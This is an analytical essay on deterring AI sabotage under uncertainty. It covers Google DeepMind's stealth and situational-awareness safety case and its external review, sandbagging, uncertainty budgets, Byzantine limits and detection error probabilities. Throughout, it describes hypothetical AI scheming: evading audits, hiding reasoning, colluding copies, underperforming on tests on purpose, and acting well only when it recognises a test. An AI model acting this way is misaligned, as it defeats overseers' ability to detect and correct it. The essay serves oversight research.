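### Abilities that weaken oversight

*Situational awareness* is an AI's ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment. In the audit example, an AI that could tell which tasks the overseer was going to audit would subvert only the unaudited ones, and no audit rate below 1 would deter it. *Stealth* is the ability to get around basic oversight, and it lowers *d* directly.

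Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can check it for signs of sabotage. An AI that could plan sabotage without leaving a readable trace would evade this check. Google DeepMind found that 99.98 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85 per cent appeared informative about the model's output. The transcripts could still omit some of what influenced the model. Google DeepMind also warns that this readability may be fragile. During training, it penalized long reasoning but, with minor exceptions, calculated other rewards without looking at the reasoning, to avoid teaching the model to write reasoning that merely looks safe.

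Reliability matters because serious sabotage usually takes many steps. An AI that completes each step with a probability of 90 per cent will complete a ten-step plan about 35 per cent of the time. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. Such unreliability protects the overseer only if failed attempts are detected, because an AI that can fail unnoticed can keep trying.

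Copies of a model can also coordinate. If each has limited access to a company's systems, their combined access may come close to an administrator's. In the audit example, suppose that copies of the model handle some of the audits and stay silent about each other's subversion. If they handled more than about 6 per cent of the audits, *d* would fall below 0.75 and the overseer could no longer deter the power-seeker. The overseer could still deter the reward-seeker unless they handled more than 75 per cent.

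### Google DeepMind's inability argument

An *inability argument* is an attempt to show that an AI could not cause a certain harm, whatever it wanted. It keeps every motivation in the set but limits the ability paired with each.

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such an argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They presented it as a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. The setting here was use inside the company. Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe its two branches:

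- To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both statements are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. Phuong and colleagues support the stealth requirement by comparing AIs with employees. They argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as good as those people at evading it. They cite expert consensus to support the situational awareness requirement.

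The second branch rests on tests. In the five stealth tests, the model has a devious objective and must achieve it without raising suspicion. In one, it works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the company's rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalizes them. In others, it must cover up evidence of an action, word prohibited content so that an automated monitor misses it, or steer a person toward a bad decision.

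Each of the eleven situational-awareness tests gives the model a task it can finish only by noticing and changing something about its own setup. For example, it may have to write a long answer when a configuration file limits it to short ones, or turn off a swear-word filter to write an angry email.

Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded on eight of the eleven situational-awareness tests in 50 attempts, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on the model family. Its best result was 42 per cent, on a test where it had to give itself access to more tools. It did better on the five stealth tests. Its success rate was low on three of them, but it succeeded about 44 per cent of the time at steering a decision and about 35 per cent of the time at exploiting a pattern in the oversight, which was similar to human performance.

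The safety case therefore depends more on the AI's lack of situational awareness than on its lack of stealth. But a score of zero on situational awareness is weaker evidence than it seems, because an AI with a true success rate of almost 6 per cent would have a 5 per cent chance of failing all 50 attempts.

### What the external review found wanting

Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months looking for flaws in the safety case. They praised its clear structure and Google DeepMind's decision to publish it. They could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they held it to the standard of a deployment decision.

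The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 an error in new trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither event involved deception. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage exceeded it.

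The outage shows that ordinary oversight does not always prevent severe harm. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because an AI that planned such a failure would still have to get a harmful change accepted without arousing suspicion. But if people approve large amounts of AI-written code with little scrutiny, the AI may need much less stealth than a highly skilled human is capable of.

Barrett and colleagues also objected to the claim that lacking either stealth or situational awareness is enough. An AI with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause harm if its prompt supplied the facts it needed. An AI with situational awareness but little stealth could persuade staff to relax the oversight. They recommended showing that the model lacks both abilities, which is considerably harder given the model's results on two of the stealth tests.

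The tests covered less than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. In the reviewers' view, only two of the five stealth tests, on covering tracks and evading a monitor, gave the safety case real support. The tests on steering decisions and exploiting oversight patterns counted weakly against it.

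They concluded that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot reliably do the tasks in the tests. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment, where a model may also have memory, tools and information built up over many sessions. Their complaint that the tests cover only the language model is a little too strong, because Google DeepMind ran it with software that helped it plan and reflect, though this was not the full system that employees would use.

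Barrett and colleagues also argued that behavioural tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for such a system. Where severe harm is possible, safety engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence through testing alone would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. No frontier developer could meet that standard, and the reviewers say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. These limits suggest that an inability argument should be one protection among several.

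### Reasons a low score may mislead

A model may *sandbag*, or underperform on tests on purpose. One reply is that a model too limited to notice a setting in its own configuration is unlikely to recognize a test and fake a failure. Barrett and colleagues consider this kind of reasoning circular, because it assumes what the tests are meant to establish, that the model lacks strategic awareness. Recognizing a test may also require different knowledge from changing a configuration file.

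How likely a model is to sandbag depends on its motivation. A reward-seeker has strong reason to do its best on a scored test. A schemer or an influence-seeker has reason to look harmless, so capability tests are least trustworthy for these two types, whose capabilities matter most.

The overseer can reduce this problem by comparing test results with the model's ordinary work, where poor performance would count against it. If a model plans long projects well but fails a test of planning a simple deception, sandbagging becomes a more plausible explanation. Readable reasoning also helps, since a model that plans to fail deliberately may write the plan down. Barrett and colleagues also recommend examining the model's internal states, which the safety case did not do.

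A model can also score low without trying to, because the testers did not bring out what it can do. Better prompts, tools or planning software might reveal the ability later, so a low score is only a lower limit on ability. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind says it tries to test models with the kind of software and computing power that people are likely to add to them, and acknowledges that others may put more effort into drawing out capabilities. Testing this way makes the estimate more realistic but cannot make it an upper limit.

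A test can also become too easy to measure a model's full capability. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of Google DeepMind's 12 hardest cybersecurity challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. The company had already prepared 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. A developer can replace a saturated test if it has a harder one ready. Saturation is also easier to notice than sandbagging, because it produces high scores, while sandbagging produces low scores that make a model look less dangerous.

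In August 2026, Anthropic reported on an unreleased system called "Model 2". The company said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). This does not establish that tests of stealth have saturated too.

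Google DeepMind's tests for scheming abilities had not saturated in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. In its February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company reported gains in machine-learning research and misalignment without giving details, and judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. This inconsistency may not last long, since developers are working to make their models more reliable.

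### Safety margins and expiry

Because measured ability is uncertain and likely to rise, the overseer should plan for an adversary somewhat more capable than the tests indicate. Suppose auditors catch 40 out of 50 planted cases of subversion. The best estimate of *d* is 0.8, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.89. The power-seeker is deterrable only if *d* is at least 0.75, so this test cannot establish that audits will deter it. At the same detection rate, auditors would need about 300 cases to bring the lower end of the interval above 0.75. Even a test of that size would tend to overestimate *d* if the planted cases were easier to spot than the AI's own sabotage.

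Google DeepMind uses a safety margin when deciding whether a model has reached a critical capability level, a threshold at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. If the company cannot rule out that a model has reached the level, it applies safeguards as though the model had. It also sets earlier "alert thresholds" to allow for progress before the next full assessment.

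In April 2026 the company introduced a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness, covering significant rather than severe harm. A model that reaches it will undergo periodic assessments of misalignment risk, including risk from internal use. But the framework defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels, so the lower threshold has no stated buffer.

A margin also has to last until the next evaluation. Suppose improvements to the AI lower *d* by 0.02 a month. An audit rate of 0.9375 stops deterring the power-seeker almost immediately, because it was only just high enough. Auditing every task lowers the payoff by another 0.03 and deters the power-seeker for two and a half months, until *d* reaches 0.75. If the overseer also offers the earlier reward of *s* = 1, which lowers the threshold to 0.6, auditing every task deters it for ten months.

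Phuong and colleagues expected their safety case to hold for immediate successors to the tested models within four months. Barrett and colleagues called this limit informal because the paper did not tie it to any measurable change. The developer is trying to improve many of the abilities the case depends on, since planning and awareness of context also make a model more useful. The reviewers recommended stating in advance what would invalidate the case, such as a new model version, a jump in test scores, wider access or evidence of a new threat.

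Changes in how people use a model can matter as much as changes in the model. In a later study, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that uses an AI agent to write code for robots working beside people. They note that frontier developers do not currently supply safety cases that such a customer could use in its own safety case. Even if they did, the company would have to estimate *d* again for its own system, because its tools, permissions and code review would differ from the developer's.

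## Can a single number set the size of the set?

Besides *d*, the robotics company must estimate how much harm the AI could do by misusing each tool and permission, and any of those estimates may be too low. If the company assumes the worst value for all of them at once, it may find no rule worth adopting. Robust optimization offers a compromise, the *budget of uncertainty*, which is a number that limits how many uncertain quantities may take their worst value at once. An overseer could then argue about one number instead of a long list of motivations. The method works well for the problems it was designed for, where the uncertain quantities are numerous and mostly unrelated.

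### Boxes and ellipsoids

Robust optimization began with full protection against uncertainty. In *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, Soyster (1973) gave the uncertain parts of a planning problem sets of possible values and accepted only plans that work for all of them. If each quantity has its own range, the possible combinations form a box. A plan must therefore be safe even in the corner where every quantity is at its worst.

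Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call this approach "extremely conservative", since the quantities in a real problem are rarely all at their worst together. They illustrate an alternative with an investor who divides one dollar among 150 shares. A dollar in share *i* is expected to be worth *mᵢ* at the end of the year, and its actual value *pᵢ* can be up to *σᵢ* higher or lower. Instead of the box, the investor plans for every outcome inside an ellipsoid:

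Σ [(*pᵢ* − *mᵢ*)/*σᵢ*]² ≤ *θ*²

A few shares can do very badly, or many can do slightly badly, but they can't all reach their lowest values unless *θ* is at least √150 (about 12.2). Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe *θ* as "a subjective value" that reflects the investor's attitude to risk.

In the paper's example, the shares with the highest average returns are also the riskiest. An investor who ignores uncertainty puts the whole dollar in the riskiest share, which averages $1.20 but has an even chance of losing 9 per cent. An investor who uses the box chooses the safest share, which averages $1.15 and, on the paper's figures, never falls below about $1.13. With *θ* = 1.5, the investor splits the dollar equally among all the shares and averages about $1.18, with a standard deviation of 1.7 cents, compared with 29 cents for the riskiest share. In 3,600 simulated years, the equal split never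 returned less than $1.11.

This result depends on the shares moving independently. If all 150 fell to their lowest values together, a case the ellipsoid excludes, the equal split would be worth about $0.98, while the box investor would still have $1.13.

An ellipsoid can protect the investor even if it contains none of the possible outcomes. Suppose each share ends the year exactly *σᵢ* above or below its expected value. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out that an ellipsoid with *θ* = 6 then leaves out every possible outcome if there are more than 36 shares. The chance of falling below the protected level is still less than one in ten million, but only because the shares are independent, so their gains and losses largely cancel out.

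### How the budget works

Ellipsoids make many problems with yes-or-no choices too hard to solve. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a simpler limit, written Γ. Each uncertain quantity has a normal value *aᵢ* and can exceed it by at most *hᵢ*. Its actual value is

*cᵢ* = *aᵢ* + *hᵢδᵢ*, where 0 ≤ *δᵢ* ≤ 1 and *δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + … + *δₙ* ≤ Γ.

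Let *xᵢ* be how heavily a plan relies on quantity *i*, and let *L* be the highest total the planner can accept. The plan must then satisfy

Σ *aᵢxᵢ* + max Σ *hᵢδᵢxᵢ* ≤ *L*,

where the maximum runs over every choice of *δ* that the budget allows.

In *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026) describe Γ as an adversary's budget for attacks. The adversary attacks the quantities with the largest *hᵢxᵢ*, and if Γ isn't a whole number, it attacks one of them only partially. At Γ = 0 every quantity keeps its normal value, so the plan has no protection. At Γ = *n* the adversary can push every quantity to its worst value, which gives Soyster's box. For problems that consist of choosing items from a list, an efficiently solvable problem remains efficiently solvable when the budget is added.

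Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a packing problem with 200 items. The planner wants the most valuable selection that stays under a weight limit, but the true weight of each item may differ from its estimate by up to 10 per cent. Full protection lowered the value of the selection by about 5.5 per cent. This loss is the *price of robustness*, the performance given up in the expected case to be protected over the whole set. At a Γ of about 37, the loss was 1.54 per cent, less than a third of the loss under full protection, and the chance of exceeding the weight limit was at most 0.57 per cent.

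### Ten channels

An overseer could apply the same reasoning to an AI system that works through ten channels, such as a code repository, a mailbox and a payment system. Suppose the overseer loses 1 unit through each channel in normal use and 3 units through each channel the AI misuses. If the AI can misuse at most Γ channels, the worst total loss is 10 + 2Γ. An overseer who can tolerate a loss of 20 is therefore safe whichever five channels the AI misuses (Γ = 5), but would have to tolerate a loss of 30 to be safe if it misused all ten.

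Bertsimas and Sim also bounded the chance that the total exceeds the limit when any number of deviations can occur. The simplest version of their bound is e^(−Γ²/(2*n*)), which is about 0.29 for *n* = 10 channels and Γ = 5. Planners still use this bound to choose Γ. *A Parametrized Complexity View on Robust Scheduling with Budgeted Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same expression for the chance that a job in a schedule finishes late, replacing *n* with the job's position in the sequence.

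They also derived a tighter version:

*B*(*n*, Γ) = 2⁻ⁿ [ (1 − *μ*) C(*n*, ⌊*ν*⌋) + Σ C(*n*, *l*) ], with the sum running from *l* = ⌊*ν*⌋ + 1 to *n*.

Here *ν* = (Γ + *n*)/2, ⌊*ν*⌋ is *ν* rounded down, *μ* is the fraction removed by rounding, and C(*n*, *l*) is the number of ways to choose *l* items from *n*. With ten channels and Γ = 5, *ν* is 7.5. The formula adds half of the 120 ways to choose seven channels to all 56 ways to choose eight or more, then divides the total, 116, by 1,024 to give about 0.11.

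The saving is largest when there are many quantities. To bring the simple bound down to 1 per cent, a planner with 1,000 quantities needs a Γ of about 96, which covers about a tenth of them. With 100 quantities Γ has to be about 30, and with ten it has to be 9.6, which is almost full protection. With five, the formula gives 6.8, which is more than the number of quantities. An overseer with a handful of independent things to count therefore gains little from choosing Γ this way.

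### Why the probability does not carry over to AI

The bound assumes that the deviations are independent and symmetric, so that each quantity is as likely to fall below its normal value as to rise above it by the same amount. In the ten-channel example, a channel would have to be as likely to gain the overseer 1 unit as to lose 3, since both are 2 units from the normal loss of 1. But misuse only raises losses. *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026) distinguishes two-sided budgeted sets, where quantities can move in either direction, from one-sided sets, like the one these channels form. If each channel had an independent 50 per cent chance of losing 3 instead of 1, the total loss would exceed 20 about 38 per cent of the time, over three times the bound of 11 per cent.

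Whether the channels fail independently matters even more. Suppose tests show that each channel has a 5 per cent chance of misuse. If the channels fail independently, the chance that six or more fail together is about 3 in a million. But if one AI model operates all ten channels, and misuses them all when it has a certain disposition and never otherwise, the ten will fail together 5 per cent of the time, with a total loss of 30. Exceeding the limit is then about 18,000 times as likely. Tests of one channel at a time can't distinguish the two cases, because each channel fails equally often in both.

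Even a modest shared cause invalidates the estimate. If 1 percentage point of each channel's 5 per cent comes from a disposition that affects all ten, the chance of exceeding the limit is still at least 1 in 100. Copies of a model have the same weights, so an overseer would need evidence to rule out a shared cause.

The bound assumes that the AI's deviations are accidents, but the AI may also choose them, as Shlegeris's argument implied an AI with a harmful disposition would. If it gains only when the total exceeds 20, it has no reason to misuse three channels and may wait until it can misuse six. How often it misused three in the past is then weak evidence of whether it will misuse six.

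Part of the original guarantee doesn't depend on probability. If no more than five channels are misused, the loss stays at or below 20, even if an intelligent adversary picks the five and misuses them all at once. This follows from adding up the losses, so it holds for every motivation. An overseer can therefore keep Γ as a stated limit on simultaneous failures, but has to justify the limit directly. Writing "Γ = 5" next to "an 11 per cent chance of failure" would wrongly suggest that the probability justifies the limit.

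### Failures that come in groups

A budget also treats all groups of the same size alike. With Γ = 2, any two quantities can reach their worst values together, even if some pairs always move together and others never do. Fairbrother and colleagues show how this affects a planner who starts from past observations. In their example, the costs of three items were either (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), so the first two always rose together and the third rose only when they didn't.

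A simple way to build a budgeted set is to take the lowest and highest value seen for each item and then choose the smallest Γ that covers every observation. Here that gives Γ = 2, and the set includes combinations that never occurred, such as (1, 0, 1). A decision based on this set has a guaranteed worst-case cost of at most twice the best achievable. If the planner instead sets the normal costs at (½, ½, 0), allows each to rise by 1 and uses Γ = 1, the guarantee improves to 1.5 times. The smaller budget gives a better guarantee here because the planner moved part of the shared rise into the normal costs, so a value of Γ means little without the normal costs and ranges used with it.

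The same method is unhelpful when the channels are copies of one model. If the only possible outcomes are that all ten channels behave normally or that all ten fail, the smallest budget covering both is Γ = 10, which gives the box again. The overseer needs to plan for only two cases, but a budget based on the number of failed channels also includes every case in between.

Fairbrother and colleagues write that it is still "largely unknown" how to construct budgeted sets from data in a principled way, after well over 20 years of work on them. Their own method guarantees performance against the observations on the list. This is useful for the Chicago bus-traffic data in one of their tests, because past traffic is a reasonable guide to future traffic. But if an AI has not yet had a good opportunity to misbehave, a list of its observed behavior would omit the most important case.

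### Budgets that stop affecting the decision

A larger Γ doesn't always lead to a different plan. Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2019), in *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization*, study a power grid whose operator pays a penalty for unused wind power. Up to a point, planning for more wind changes how the operator runs the other generators. Beyond that point, the best plan stays the same however much wind the operator allows for, because the other generators have a minimum output and the grid can absorb only so much power. Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh call the extra budget "ineffective" and recommend planning for the worst case that can still affect the decision.

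AI oversight has similar thresholds. If access controls keep an AI out of four of the ten channels, every Γ above 6 gives the same worst case, a loss of 22. Once an overseer has decided not to deploy a system, adding more dangerous types to the set can't change that decision. An overseer who finds such a threshold doesn't need to settle whether Γ should be 7 or 9.

However, increasing the budget can still raise the loss after it stops changing the plan. In the power grid, the penalty for unused wind keeps rising after the operator has run out of useful responses. An overseer who dropped the "ineffective" part of the set would choose the same rule but underestimate the harm it might allow. That could lead to the wrong decision about whether to deploy at all, so the overseer should use the full set to make that decision.

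### Limits on the size of each error

A number can also set the size by limiting how wrong each estimate can be, instead of how many can be wrong. In the robust version of a Stackelberg game described earlier, Kroer and colleagues give each of the follower's payoffs an interval of possible values. They tested this in a game where two patrols try to catch an intruder heading for one of three targets, worth 5, 10 and 3 to the intruder. The leader planned the patrols using intervals of a given width. Kroer and colleagues then changed the true values of the targets and recorded the leader's worst result.

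| Width of intervals | Leader's payoff if the plan's assumptions hold | Worst payoff, errors up to 1 | Worst payoff, errors up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.842 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0.758 | 0.616 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 40 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

An interval of width 2 covers errors of up to 1 in either direction, and the leader gets the planned 0.688 as long as the errors stay within that range. When the errors are larger, the leader can do worse than with no protection, getting 0.417 instead of 0.474. An interval of width 4 gives the leader 0.667 in every case tested, only 0.021 less than the planned 0.688. A moderate limit is not always a sensible compromise, so an overseer should test a rule against errors somewhat larger than the ones it was built for.

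The leader's payoff can also drop suddenly as the intervals widen. In a small poker game against an opponent who looks only one step ahead, widening the intervals from 0.01 to 0.5 reduced the payoff from 1.35 to 1.15, and widening them to 1 reduced it to 0.25.

In the audit example, suppose the overseer starts from the reward-seeker, with a gain *b* of 1 and a loss *p* of 4, and sets an interval limit that allows each estimate to be wrong by up to *w*. The hardest type to deter then has a gain of 1 + *w* and a loss of 4 − *w*, so its ratio *b*/(*b* + *p*) is (1 + *w*)/5. With *d* at 0.8, the required audit rate is (1 + *w*)/4. Each unit increase in *w* raises that rate by 0.25 and lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.125.

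The power-seeker's loss is only 1, so *w* has to be 3 to include it. The set then also contains a type nobody had proposed, with a gain of 4 and a loss of 1, and the overseer has to audit every task. The robust value is 0.5, compared with 0.53 when the overseer lists just the two types. Intervals on several quantities form a box, so they don't need an independence assumption, but they add combinations that may not match any plausible motivation.

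### The one-third limit on corrupt participants

Computer scientists designing systems that must work even when some parts are hostile use a limit that needs no probabilities. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the problem as one of generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. If participants can alter the messages they pass on, the loyal ones can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than a third of all participants are traitors, so a system with *f* traitors needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants. Systems that meet this condition are called Byzantine fault tolerant.

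The case of three participants shows why the limit is one third. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. One lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other reports hearing "retreat". Either the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases. A third lieutenant can break the tie, so four participants can cope with one traitor.

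This result holds even if the traitors coordinate and lie in whatever way does the most damage, so it models a strategic AI better than an assumption of random errors does. A group of ten reviewers could tolerate three hostile members. But the condition describes what a design can withstand, and gives no reason to believe that only three will be hostile. If all ten are copies of one model with a harmful disposition, the number of traitors may jump straight from zero to ten.

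The fraction also depends on the task and the tools available. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that if nobody can forge another participant's signature and messages reliably arrive on time, the loyal participants can agree on an order no matter how many traitors there are. An overseer who keeps tamper-proof records of what each AI reported may therefore need fewer honest AIs. But honest reviewers can agree and still be wrong, since they may all miss the same well-hidden flaw.

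### What the budget should count

*A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (2026) uses a whole-number budget for how many products can have their worst level of demand at once. Counting products is reasonable for a retailer. A recession could lower demand for all of them together, but the retailer can see from its sales records how often this happens. For an AI system, the budget could count traits, copies, channels or attempts, and the choice of what to count matters as much as the number.

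Counting traits seems the most natural choice, since the uncertainty set is meant to describe motivations and abilities. Suppose the overseer again starts from the reward-seeker, with *b* = 1, *p* = 4 and *d* = 0.8, and considers worst values of *b* = 3, *p* = 1 and *d* = 0.5. The budget limits how many of the three can take their worst value.

| Γ | Hardest case to deter | Audit rate needed | Robust value |
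|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 1 | *p* falls to 1 | 0.625 | 0.69 |
| 2 | *p* falls to 1 and *d* to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | All three | 1.5 (impossible) | 0 (not deployed) |

These figures depend on how the overseer divides up the AI's character. The power-seeker differs from the reward-seeker in both *b* and *p*, so a budget of one leaves it out. But its high gain and low loss both come from a single aim, the desire for power. If the overseer counts that aim as one trait, a budget of one includes the power-seeker, and the robust value falls from 0.69 to 0.53. A budget of two then also allows the power-seeker to be hard to detect, and no audit rate deters it. The AI is the same under both counts, so until somebody can identify separate traits inside a model, a budget of this kind mostly reflects how the overseer chose to describe the AI.

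Copies are easier to count, but they are rarely separate sources of risk. If training produced the harmful motivation, it makes no sense to assume that at most 10 of 100 copies are corrupt, because all 100 have it. Counting copies is more reasonable when the motivation begins in one copy, for example because an outsider manipulated a single conversation. Even then, the number has to allow for the motivation spreading to other copies.

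Counting separately trained models avoids part of this problem. Suppose the overseer in the ten-channel example assigns five channels to each of two different models. If one model is hostile, the loss is 10 + 2 × 5 = 20, just within the tolerance. If a single hostile model ran all ten channels, the loss would be 30. But the two models may share training data, methods or principles, so the overseer would need evidence that they are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

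An advantage of counting channels is that the overseer can enforce the limit. If the AI can reach only five channels, it can't misuse more than five, and the limit of 20 holds for any disposition and any number of copies. The budget is then part of the commitment, and its justification depends on the access controls. The limit has to apply to all copies together and cover access through people, such as the employee whom Claude Opus 4.5 helped to write a post.

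An overseer can also enforce a limit on attempts, for example by shutting the system down the first time an audit finds subversion. In the audit example, with *q* at 0.9375 and *d* at 0.8, each attempt has a 75 per cent chance of detection. If detections are independent, the chance that six attempts in a row go undetected is 0.25⁶, or about 1 in 4,000. Some use of probability is justified here because the overseer chooses which tasks to audit by lottery, which makes that part of the calculation random whatever the AI's motivations.

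If *d*, the chance that an audit recognizes subversion, is 0.8, that could mean that every audit has a 20 per cent chance of missing any given sabotage, or that audits always catch four methods of sabotage and never catch a fifth. In the second case, an AI that has settled on the fifth method would succeed every time. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI uses that method, the chance of six undetected attempts in a row rises from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 5. A shutdown rule would also prevent little sabotage if 1,000 copies each make one attempt before anybody reads the first alert. The overseer would have to limit how many tasks can run before their audits are complete, and could then use that limit as Γ.

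## How far can evidence shrink the set?

Enforced limits on channels or attempts restrict what an AI can do, but the overseer still has to decide which motivations to plan for, and tests can help. A model's good behavior in a test is a reason to remove power-seekers from the set if a power-seeker would almost certainly have misbehaved in that test, but not if it would have behaved as well as a harmless model. This suggests that the set should keep every disposition that the available tests could not have distinguished from a benign one.

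### Detection error probabilities

The rule comes from robust control in economics, which studies people who rely on a model of the economy but suspect that it is slightly wrong, and so want a policy that works well for a range of similar models. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) keeps that range realistic by using *detection error probabilities*, which measure how easily somebody could mistake one model for another.

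*A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) notes that macroeconomists often assume people know the true model, because an endless record of data would eventually expose any error. Real records are finite, so the paper excludes the models that a finite record would reject and keeps those that are hard to tell apart from the model in use.

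Suppose a tester has to decide whether a reference model or an alternative produced some data. She works out how probable the data are under each and picks the model that makes them more probable. This is a likelihood-ratio test. She may wrongly pick the alternative when the reference model is true, or the reference model when the alternative is true. The detection error probability, *p*, is the average of these two error rates, which Anderson and colleagues write as

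*p* = ½ E[min(*L*, 1)].

Here *L* is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the reference model, and E is the average over data that the reference model would produce. If the two models always produce the same data, *L* is 1 and *p* is ½, so the tester can do no better than guess. If they differ, *p* falls towards zero as she collects more data.

The decision maker then chooses a cutoff and keeps every model whose *p* is at least that high. A lower cutoff gives a larger set. The choice is a judgement, but a given cutoff means the same thing from one problem to another, which isn't true of other ways to express caution. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online economics lecture, illustrates this with 235 quarters of US data. An investor whose worst-case model has a *p* of 10 per cent has doubts that are equally hard to dismiss under two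 descriptions of economic growth, but she behaves as if her risk-aversion coefficient were about 34 under one and about 168 under the other.

A model that is hard to distinguish from the baseline can still imply large losses. In one of QuantEcon's calculations, with a *p* of 3 per cent, the pessimistic model lowers each quarter's growth by about 0.25 standard deviations. The two models' forecasts for any single quarter are nearly the same, but after 60 years the pessimistic model's forecast of consumption is roughly 25 per cent lower.

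Hansen and Sargent usually calculate *p* for the model that would do the most harm under a particular policy, so the set can change with the policy. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) instead compares methods using one set, fixed in advance, whose members all have a *p* at or above the cutoff. This suits an overseer comparing several audit rules, because every rule is tested against the same dispositions.

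### A record of 300 clean tests

Suppose a benign model never misbehaves, and an AI system has just completed 300 independent test runs without misbehaving. A disposition that misbehaves in a share *r* of test runs would produce such a record with probability (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. A tester who sees a clean record picks "benign", so she is never wrong about a benign model, and the detection error probability is

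*p* = ½(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰.

With a cutoff of 10 per cent, a disposition stays in the set if (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰ is at least 0.2, so the overseer must keep every disposition that misbehaves in at most about 0.54 per cent of test runs. A disposition that misbehaves in 1 per cent of them has a *p* of about 2.5 per cent and can be left out.

This cutoff is more lenient than it looks. Since the tester makes no errors about benign models, an average error rate of 10 per cent means a 20 per cent chance of missing the harmful disposition. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the overseer needs a cutoff of 2.5 per cent, which keeps in the set dispositions that misbehave in up to about 1 per cent of test runs. Even at the 10 per cent cutoff, the overseer would need about 161,000 clean runs to exclude a disposition that misbehaves once in 100,000 runs.

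These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. If it recognizes 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves only a tenth as often in tests as in real work. Dispositions to misbehave in up to about 5.4 per cent of real runs then stay in the set. The table applies this to the audit example, where honest work is worth 1 to the overseer and uncaught subversion is worth −10.

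| Share of tests recognized | Highest real misbehaviour rate still in the set | Overseer's worst payoff without audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.54% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 1.1% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 5.4% | 0.41 |
| 99% | 54% | −4.9 |

Auditing about 94 per cent of tasks deters even the power-seeker and gives the overseer a payoff of 0.53. If the model recognizes at most half of the tests, 300 clean runs are therefore enough evidence to stop auditing. If it recognizes more than about 87 per cent, the overseer does better to keep auditing. The same would be true if the harm from one uncaught subversion were 1,000 instead of 10, because the worst payoff without audits would then be about −4.4 even if the model recognized no tests.

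Anderson and colleagues call their test "too simple" in some ways, because it treats the two models as equally likely and the two errors as equally bad. Neither is true of AI oversight. Suppose the overseer starts from Carlsmith's 25 per cent estimate for scheming, and that the schemer would misbehave in 0.54 per cent of tests. The clean record is five times as probable under a benign model as under the schemer, so the estimate falls to about 6 per cent, which is still above the 4 per cent at which planning for the power-seeker is worthwhile in the audit example. The overseer would need a cutoff of about 6 per cent, instead of 10, for the two approaches to agree.

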